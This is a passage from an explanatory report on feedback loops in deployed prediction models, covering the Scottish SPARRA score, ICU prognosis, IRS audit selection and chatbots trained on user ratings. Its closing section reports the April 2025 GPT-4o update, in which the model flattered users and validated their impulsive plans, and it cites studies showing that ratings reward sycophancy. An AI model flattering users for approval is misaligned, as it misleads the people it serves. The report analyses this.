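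It is unclear whether doctors have ever seen version 4, alone or combined with version 3. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (February 2024), Thoma, Rogers and colleagues expected it to go into national use that year. In *Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care* (October 2024), Villegas reported that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting it to health professionals. The developers' undated web page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still describes deployment as coming soon, with version 4 "replacing" version 3. Taken literally, that would be the naive update the developers warned against, but the page is short and may leave out the detail about the higher score.

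### When a poor prognosis stops treatment

SPARRA directs extra care towards people with high predicted risk, but in intensive care a high predicted risk of death may be a reason to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible consequences with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO can save people whose lungs have failed, but it uses a lot of resources and often causes complications, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent.

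In the example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors follow the rule and withhold ECMO from patients like this one, and those patients die. The hospital retrains the model on those deaths, and the new version predicts a 0 per cent chance of survival.

That zero may accurately describe what happens to these patients without ECMO, but doctors need to know what would happen with it, and none of these patients in the new data received it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO might improve in the meantime. If better machines raised these patients' survival to 25 per cent, for instance, the hospital's records would not show it. Unlike a lender that has rejected a good borrower, the hospital sees what happens next, and the patient's death seems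 to confirm its decision.

When predicted survival drops from 9 to 0 per cent, the mistake becomes harder to undo, although the next patient would have been refused ECMO either way. A few unexpected survivors could lift a prediction of 9 per cent back above the threshold, but lifting a prediction of zero would take far more.

Balcarcel and colleagues offer no data from a hospital where this has happened, but the practice it depends on is real. For example, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer who have a poor prognosis.

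The loop runs in the opposite direction when a forecast of a bad outcome makes doctors more likely to treat a patient, rather than less, and the same hospital could have both kinds of loop on different wards. Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

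### How a harmful model can stay accurate

Hospitals often monitor a deployed model by checking whether its AUC has fallen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this check can miss serious harm. In the paper's main example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them, even though they are the ones who benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

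To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 extra deaths, all in the group with the worse forecast. These deaths raise the model's AUC, which measures how well the model separates survivors from non-survivors.

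The general proof uses the same reasoning. It assumes that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, that the model divides patients into two groups and only one now gets treatment, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment has changed, so only that group's outcomes can change. If the treatment helps everyone and now goes only to patients with a good forecast, the gap between the groups cannot narrow and the AUC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was at the start. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

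A model that helps patients can fail the same check. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. If doctors use the model to treat the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks to 20, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would withdraw this one, despite the 20 heart attacks it helped prevent, and keep the model that led to deaths.

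Under the proof's assumptions, a hospital can tell from the change in AUC whether the policy helped, as long as it also knows which patients it treated before.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Treatment before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
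| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this only for retrospective checks of models that hospitals deployed without a proper test. The proof doesn't yet cover cases where earlier treatment varied from patient to patient, as it usually has, or models that use anything beyond a single binary feature.

Checking calibration would at least reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 40 per cent of people with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent now do. But a loss of calibration does not show that a model is harmful, because any model that improves outcomes must lose calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either left everybody's treatment unchanged or changed it only for people to whom the treatment makes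 no difference.

Retraining would remove even this warning. The next version would predict 20 per cent survival for people with fast-growing tumours, the centre would still refuse them radiotherapy, and 20 per cent would survive. The model would then be stable, with perfect calibration and a higher AUC than the original, but the 20 avoidable deaths would continue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, and that tracking this would not reveal the problem.

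### When the doctor's opinion is the label

Some medical labels record events, such as deaths and emergency admissions, but many others are judgements, such as a diagnosis a doctor makes from a scan. A doctor who defers to the model when recording a diagnosis can copy the model's mistake into the next version's training data, even if the patient's condition has not changed. Adam and colleagues studied this kind of loop in 2020 and 2022.

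Errors could build up from one version of a model to the next. Suppose each version misses 5 of every 100 true cases through its own limitations, plus any cases absent from its training labels. Doctors accept the model's answer without question half the time and otherwise diagnose correctly. The first version misses 5 cases, so 2.5 are missing from the records used to train the second. The second version then misses 7.5 cases and the third misses 8.75, and later versions approach a limit of 10.

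The limit is the model's own error divided by one minus the rate of deference. This is the same formula as for the faulty clock in video recommendation, with deference in place of φ. If doctors deferred 90 per cent of the time, the model would end up missing 50 cases in every 100. The hospital's records would then contain 55 of the 100 cases, and the model would find 50 of those, so a hospital that tested the model against these records would measure a miss rate of only 9 per cent.

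Real errors would accumulate less regularly than in this calculation, because doctors also make their own mistakes, and a patient with a missed illness often comes back sicker and gets the right diagnosis, which corrects the record. The calculation suggests that deference matters most when it is nearly complete, since raising it from 50 to 90 per cent makes the eventual miss rate five times as high. A hospital could limit the damage by having doctors record their own diagnosis for a random sample of patients before they see the model's.

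### Leaving some patients without a score

A hold-out set can keep a score's effects out of its own training data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing some patients at random to receive no score. Doctors treat them as well as they can without one, and the next version of the score is trained only on data from these patients. It therefore estimates the risk patients face before anyone acts on a score, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to act.

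The choice has to be random. Patients who had a high score but got no extra care can't stand in for a random group, because their doctors probably had reasons for not giving it. The roughly 20 per cent of Scots without a SPARRA score can't either, since many of them have had little contact with the health service. In the version 4 data, only 3.4 per cent of people excluded from the study had an emergency admission or died, against 8.9 per cent of those included. Those excluded were mostly people with no version 3 score.

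The harm to held-out patients depends on how much the score helps. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk, so a score called ASPRE helps doctors choose who should take it. Women in a hold-out set would go without the score at their first scan, so doctors would prescribe aspirin to the right women less often, and more women in the set would develop pre-eclampsia.

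A larger hold-out set exposes more women to this loss but gives everyone else a more accurate score. As an invented example, suppose a hospital system cares for 100,000 women. Going without a score raises a woman's risk by one percentage point compared with having a perfect score. Errors in a score trained on n held-out women add 10/n to the risk of each woman who gets it.

| Women held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases among the rest | Total |
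|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 490 | 510 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10 | 510 |

The best size here is 10,000, or one woman in ten. With 400,000 women, it would be 20,000, or one in twenty. The share is smaller because adding data improves a score less and less, however many people use it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a result of this kind for risks that drift over time, so that the score needs regular updates. With hold-out sets, the total cost need not grow faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost. If a method leaves some average error in the scores however much data it has, the cost grows in proportion to N. They argue that hold-out sets are therefore better than naive updating or keeping the old score forever, at least in a large population. The proof assumes that a more accurate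 score leads directly to more prevention. If doctors mostly ignored the score, held-out patients would lose little, but updating it would also achieve little.

On this basis, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set, because without one the whole population gets worse care. But the women who go without a score are not the ones who benefit from the next version. Even if a hold-out set reduces total harm, that doesn't settle whether a hospital may impose some of the harm on people chosen by lot, or whether it needs their consent. The Vallejos Group considers clinical equipoise one of the relevant principles. Equipoise means genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better, and it is a common justification for randomising patients in trials.

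Equipoise is hard to claim for a score that has already proved useful, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues believe ASPRE has. It is easier to claim for scores like SPARRA, if their impact is as poorly understood as Kingston and colleagues describe. A hold-out set in Scotland could then supply clean data for the next version and show whether the scores prevent admissions.

Withholding some patients' scores would not completely remove SPARRA's influence on their care. A family doctor who has used SPARRA for years may have learned which kinds of patient it flags, and may give them extra care even when their scores are missing. The held-out patients would then appear to be at lower risk than patients in a health service that had never had a score, and the next version would still underestimate their risk somewhat.

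### Trials and predictions for each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model, then compare patient outcomes between those with it and those without. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show more deaths where doctors used the model, whatever its AUC. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

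Trials can be expensive and hard to organise, and Balcarcel and colleagues add that the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends. A trial of one version also doesn't show that the next is safe. But the group treated without the model can serve as a hold-out set, so a trial also gives the health service suitable data for the next version.

The other main alternative is "prediction under intervention", in which the model gives a separate forecast for each treatment the doctor might choose. An ordinary model gives one forecast for each patient, which mixes the effects of the patient's condition with those of whatever treatment doctors usually gave. In the numerical example, prediction under intervention would give a patient with a fast-growing tumour a 40 per cent chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without. For a slow-growing tumour it would give 60 per cent either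 way. The centre would then see that it was about to withdraw radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it.

In principle, retraining such a model need not create a loop, because changing who gets treated does not change the forecast for any particular treatment. But the model needs enough patients who received each option. In the ECMO example, once doctors had stopped giving transplant patients ECMO, no method could estimate their survival with it from the new data alone.

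Balcarcel and colleagues would prefer to build these models on data from randomised trials. Ordinary hospital records are suitable only if they contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to patients who seemed strong, for example, and nobody recorded that impression, the model's estimate of the treatment's benefit would include survival that was due to the patients' general health.

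SPARRA has a more basic problem, which is that Scotland does not collect family doctors' records centrally, apart from prescriptions. The national data therefore leave out most of what doctors do in response to a score. Without that information, a new version of SPARRA can't distinguish patients who were never in much danger from patients whose doctors kept them out of hospital.

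## Tax audits and the use of random checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, audits a random sample of tax returns as well as returns that look suspicious. It trains one of its main scores on the random sample alone, which serves much like a hold-out set of patients would for a hospital.

The agency needs the sample because an audit is usually the only way to learn whether a return was accurate. For the 2014 tax year, it chose about one in every 190 individual returns for an ordinary audit. It has little direct knowledge of whether the rest were accurate, which is the same selective labels problem that lenders face.

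### How the IRS scores returns

The Discriminant Function (DIF) score estimates how likely an audit of a tax return is to find a significant error. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that combines the entries on a return into the single number that best separates two groups. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an ordinary audit.

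The Dependent Database is a separate system for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes and pays more to those with children. It checks claims against records of births and custody, and applies rules and risk scores. In 2014 it selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, with no human review of the selection.

If such scores were trained only on returns the agency had chosen to audit, they would tend to repeat its past choices. Suppose the IRS had spent years auditing parents who claimed the credit and rarely audited self-employed builders. Its files would show many wrongly claimed children and hardly any unreported cash, so a model trained on them would again select parents for audit. Ordinary audits also check only particular issues, so an audit about where a child lives would probably miss cash income that the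 same taxpayer had hidden.

Audit results can be wrong as well as selective. The IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, note that people who do not reply may still be eligible, and that Black taxpayers fail to reply more often. A model trained on these results would partly predict who does not reply.

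### The National Research Program

The random audits are part of the National Research Program, which began with returns for 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, examined the plan beforehand. According to GAO's *Tax Administration*, the IRS intended to review 49,000 returns out of more than 129 million. The IRS had last done a detailed study in the late 1980s, so it was relying on old information about who paid what they owed, as GAO pointed out in 2003.

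The IRS stratifies the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, then choosing at random within each group. Taxpayers in some groups are more likely to be chosen, so statisticians weight the results to restore the right proportions. Examiners check almost every line of the return. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report, to find new kinds of error and to train DIF.

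Random audits take a lot of examiners' time, and they made up only about 2 per cent of audits for 2014. They also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, 53 per cent of randomly chosen returns led to less than $200 in extra tax. The programme has shrunk under these pressures, from about 47,000 returns for 2001 to between 13,500 and 15,500 a year from 2010 to 2014.

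Random selection also protects taxpayers from officials who might target them. After it emerged that the programme had audited two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had often attacked, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog for the IRS, investigated how the agency drew its samples for 2017 and 2019. It published its findings in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka reports that TIGTA found the original selection of more than 10,900 returns to be properly random, but that the IRS later ran short of resources for the audits. If staff cut a sample by dropping the returns that looked slowest to check, the remainder would no longer be random.

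### Weighting each audit by its chance of selection

A sample can represent all tax returns even when some are much more likely to be chosen than others, as long as the agency knows each return's chance of selection. For example, it might audit half of all business returns but only one in 50 returns from people with ordinary wages.

| | Business returns | Wage returns | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|
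| Filed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Contain an error | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| Audited | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| Errors found | 200 | 9 | 209 |
| Weight per audit | 2 | 50 | |
| Errors found × weight | 400 | 450 | 850 |

Auditors find errors in 209 of 680 returns, or 31 per cent, although the true rate is 8.5 per cent. To correct this, the agency weights each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection. Each audited business return then counts as two returns and each audited wage return as 50. The weighted total is 850 errors in 10,000 returns, which matches the true rate.

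This method is called inverse-probability weighting. A return with probability p of being selected counts 1/p times in the total if it is selected and zero times if it is not. On average it therefore counts p × 1/p = 1 time, whatever p is. Engineers can use the same weights when they train a model, so that kinds of return that are common but seldom audited do not get too little weight.

The estimate is noisy when returns have only a small chance of being audited. If auditors happened to find 12 faulty wage returns instead of nine, the estimate would rise from 8.5 to 10 per cent.

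If wage returns had no chance of selection, their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. The agency could still estimate 400 errors among business returns from its audits, but anywhere from none to all 9,000 of the wage returns could be wrong. The overall error rate could be anything from 4 to 94 per cent, and auditing every business return would not narrow that range. The agency could use a model to estimate the rate for wage returns from the business audits, but it would have no data to check the estimate.

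### The price of random checks

Random audits usually bring in less money than targeted ones. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, measured the difference by treating the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Because they knew the result of every audit, they could simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every method began with two years of random selection, then retrained its model on the returns it had audited.

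The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and estimates the population's average underpayment from the model's predictions. The researchers' alternative, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It draws more often from the groups with high predictions but picks at random within each group, so every return has a known chance of being audited and the weights can be applied.

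In the table, bias is the average gap between the estimate and the truth over 20 repeats, and spread is the standard deviation between repeats. "No change" means less than $200 of extra tax.

| Method | Extra tax found | Audits with no change | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
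| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found about 5 per cent less tax than greedy selection, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing audits entirely at random found 71 per cent less. Building randomness into targeted audits therefore looks much cheaper than running a separate random programme of the same size.

But an unbiased estimate can be far from the truth in any one attempt. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31 per cent for the first version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 19 per cent for greedy selection. A method that chose some returns at random and the rest by highest prediction did better than either. It found $41.3 million, and its model-based estimate had a typical error of about 10 per cent, including a bias of 6.1 per cent.

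Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. Their argument is stronger for a real tax agency than for this small test, because with 15,000 audits instead of 600, the spread should fall to roughly a fifth of its size, while the bias need not fall at all.

Greedy selection did surprisingly well on revenue, given that after the first two years it learned only from returns it had selected. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident. Its predictions were imprecise and the mix of returns changed from year to year, so it kept selecting many returns that a random sample would also have included. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. In this test, learning from its own selections distorted the population estimate but did not noticeably reduce revenue.

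### Evasion that auditors miss

Examiners can miss underpayment even when returns are chosen at random, so the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for the amount it thinks they missed. It uses the adjusted results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, which it projected at $688 billion for 2021. GAO's *Tax Gap* reviewed the method in 2024 and found that the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate from the audits.

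Elzayn and colleagues cite research by Guyton and colleagues that found the misses concentrated among people with the highest incomes. Much of that income can pass through partnerships, which may have thousands of partners, some of them partnerships themselves. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes how hard it is to trace money through these layers to the person who owes the tax.

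Suppose an employee hides $1,000 in income and the examiner finds all of it, while an investor hides $5,000 through partnerships and the examiner finds $800. A model trained on these two audits would rank the employee as the bigger risk. Weighting cannot correct this, because it accounts for how returns entered the sample, not for what examiners missed. The national adjustment makes the total more realistic, but it does not identify which returns omitted the undetected income.

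### Audit rates for Black taxpayers

Random audits helped researchers explain a racial gap in the IRS's ordinary audits. The IRS does not collect data on race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. Their formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. They checked the probabilities against North Carolina voter records, in which about 2.5 million taxpayers had stated their race, and found them reasonably accurate.

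They then measured the gap in two ways. The first counts someone with a 70 per cent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability. The line rises by 1.34 points between 0 and 100 per cent. The North Carolina records indicated that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it. On this evidence, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

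The IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others partly because they are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), and it audits EITC claimants more than most people. Even among claimants, it audited about 3 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1 per cent of others. The IRS did not use race to select returns, but it audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

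To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing the same share of claimants to audit. Some simulations ranked people by the amount they had wrongly claimed in refundable credits, which can pay out more than a person owes in tax. Others ranked them by their total underreported tax.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
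|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows for true amounts apply the Oracle Test to real data. Even a perfect forecast of credit overclaims would have led to more audits of Black claimants, while a perfect forecast of total underreporting would have led to fewer. Public documents describe the Dependent Database's purpose as finding ineligible credit claims, and the simulation with that target comes close to the agency's actual choices.

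The target matters because different groups make different mistakes. Errors about which children a taxpayer may claim were more common among Black claimants. The researchers suggest this is partly because the rules suit married couples better than unmarried ones. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Some of them earned too much for the credit but reported so little that they seemed to qualify.

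The choice of target explains only part of the gap. With credit overclaims as the target, the gap was 1.08 percentage points under perfect prediction but 1.96 under the agency's own selection. Birth records may explain some of the difference, since they lack the father's details more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim, which leaves the system with less evidence that a father is entitled to his claim.

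Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, with no sign of the runaway growth that simulations of policing produce. Their study did not test for feedback, but it shows that a large disparity can persist without feedback if the agency keeps pursuing the same target with the same incomplete records.

Pursuing total underreporting would raise the average cost of an EITC audit from about $33 to $345. Returns with substantial business income, which cost the IRS about $370 each to audit, against $23 for others, would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of those audited. But selecting returns with the predicted-underreporting model also uncovered about $4,200 more per return than selecting them with the credit model, before appeals and unpaid debts. The main obstacle is staffing, since these audits need more hours and better-trained examiners.

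### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. In a letter that May, Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, promised that the IRS would use estimates of race only for research and never to choose whom to audit. In September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal research had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency had changed how its scores used information about where children live, and it planned two pilots and far fewer postal audits of credit claims.

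TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports 86,521 new EITC audits in the division that handles most of them, down from 183,607 the year before. The cut should narrow the overall racial gap, because the gap was largest among EITC claimants. It would not by itself change how audits are distributed within that group. If the IRS halved every claimant's chance of an audit, Black claimants would still be audited at about three times the rate of others.

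The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and has planned pilots of other selection methods. One pilot tests a model that looks for false business expenses, as Elzayn and colleagues suggested. Another was due to test a machine-learning replacement for the Dependent Database's rules. The agency had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, and had more success for mothers than for fathers. In May 2025, it had no results to report, and TIGTA found that it had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap in audit rates. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but no later figure for the gap appears to be public.

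Since then the agency has lost much of its capacity to do this work. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its research group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The agency's head now wants AI to make up for some of the missing staff, Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. A review found hundreds of uses of AI at the IRS, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

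### What outside reviewers could see

The academics, Elzayn and colleagues, had the most detailed view. They worked with IRS and Treasury staff and had anonymised data on 148 million returns. In exchange, they had to keep the details of the selection process confidential, so other researchers cannot fully check their account of it.

GAO and TIGTA can question officials and read internal plans, which helps them learn whether an agency checks its own work. GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, from April 2024, found that the main test of the Dependent Database was the share of audits that led to no change in the tax due. By that standard, an audit that corrects a $300 mistake is as successful as one that uncovers $30,000 or one that the taxpayer lost by not replying. TIGTA noticed in 2021 that EITC audits were disproportionately common in five southern states, but without data on race it could not measure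 the racial gap directly.

The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had to rely more on what officials told it. Its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not establish whether the IRS's changes would work, or verify the agency's claim that dishonest tax preparers helped to explain the gap. The agency's figures suggest that these preparers' contribution was limited. Black taxpayers were 20 per cent of EITC claimants and 26 per cent of those who used high-risk preparers. Even if the IRS had audited only those preparers' clients, all at the same rate, Black claimants would have been audited at just 1.4 times the rate of others.

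Several of the IRS's newer AI models look for unusual combinations of entries on current returns rather than learning from past audits. In its second report of May 2025, TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no process to check whether the newer models selected returns better than older methods. It recommended using audit results to refine the models and checking the models for drift. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing, and the federal oversight website lists the recommendations as open.

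Using audit results would help the agency notice if a model was flagging harmless oddities. It could also create the loop that DIF avoids, because the results would come from returns the models had selected. The IRS could limit the problem by keeping some audits random and recording every return's chance of selection, but its record-keeping may not yet be good enough. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the agency had not finished documenting several elements of the models used in a pilot to choose returns for the National Research Program itself. If those elements affect a return's chance of selection, later analysts will not be able to calculate the right weights.

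## Language models trained on their users' reactions

The IRS can send an examiner to find out whether a tax return was accurate. A company that runs a chatbot can't check most conversations this way, so it often relies on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. The model directly influences this measured outcome, because a different answer to the same question might have received a different rating.

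Companies use such ratings in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually combines scores for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. If one score reflects users' approval, training favours answers that win approval, including ones that please people without helping them.

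### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

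OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several improvements, including better memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

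OpenAI has not published the weight it gave each reward, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. The reward based on ratings gives the candid answer 3 points and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 6.00 |
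| 15% | 7.25 | 6.45 |
| 30% | 6.50 | 6.90 |

The primary reward still scores the candid answer higher in every row, but once ratings have more than a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, so a small change in the reward weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Two changes that each moved 15 per cent of the weight to ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would take ratings past that threshold. Similarly, each part of OpenAI's update had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

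### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial partly measured what training had just rewarded.

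Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI states that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported a stronger warning. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because people in the trial came back to ChatGPT more often. In both accounts,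 the company gave encouraging user data more weight than its own experts' doubts.

OpenAI monitored early use and users' feedback over the first weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the update lasted only a few days, the incident does not show whether flattery would have kept growing if OpenAI had trained later versions on the ratings that flattering responses received.

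### Who gives ratings

Most people never rate an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the company's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. A reward built from hearts therefore has a strong reporting bias towards these conversations.

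The few ratings users give can also favour the worse answer. Suppose 1,000 people show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. If the chatbot praises the plan, 30 press thumbs-up and 5 press thumbs-down. If it points out the flaw, 15 press each button. Praise gets 86 per cent approval and the warning gets 50 per cent, although the warning may have kept many of the people who pressed nothing from losing money. Anyone who follows the praise and loses money a year later will have rated the answer long before.

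The mix of people who give ratings can drift too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They suggest that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain. Emotional conversations would then make up more of the rated sample, even if they had not become more common overall. A model trained on the newest ratings would learn from a different mix of conversations.

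### Approval and benefit

Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to find conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs or let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe risks were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, where the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

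The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that harm had already happened. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still better than average. When they had let the chatbot make a judgement or choose an action for them, such as by sending a message it wrote, their ratings were much worse than average, and many expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that people notice during the conversation.

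This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who were already convinced of a conspiracy theory might also rate chatbots generously for other reasons.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. Those who got the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The study measured people's intentions, so it can't show how the conflicts turned out.

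### A coding agent that learns from use

The software company Cursor makes Composer, an AI agent that edits code for programmers on request. Programmers show what they think of its work by keeping its edits, undoing them or complaining in their next message. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns these reactions into rewards.

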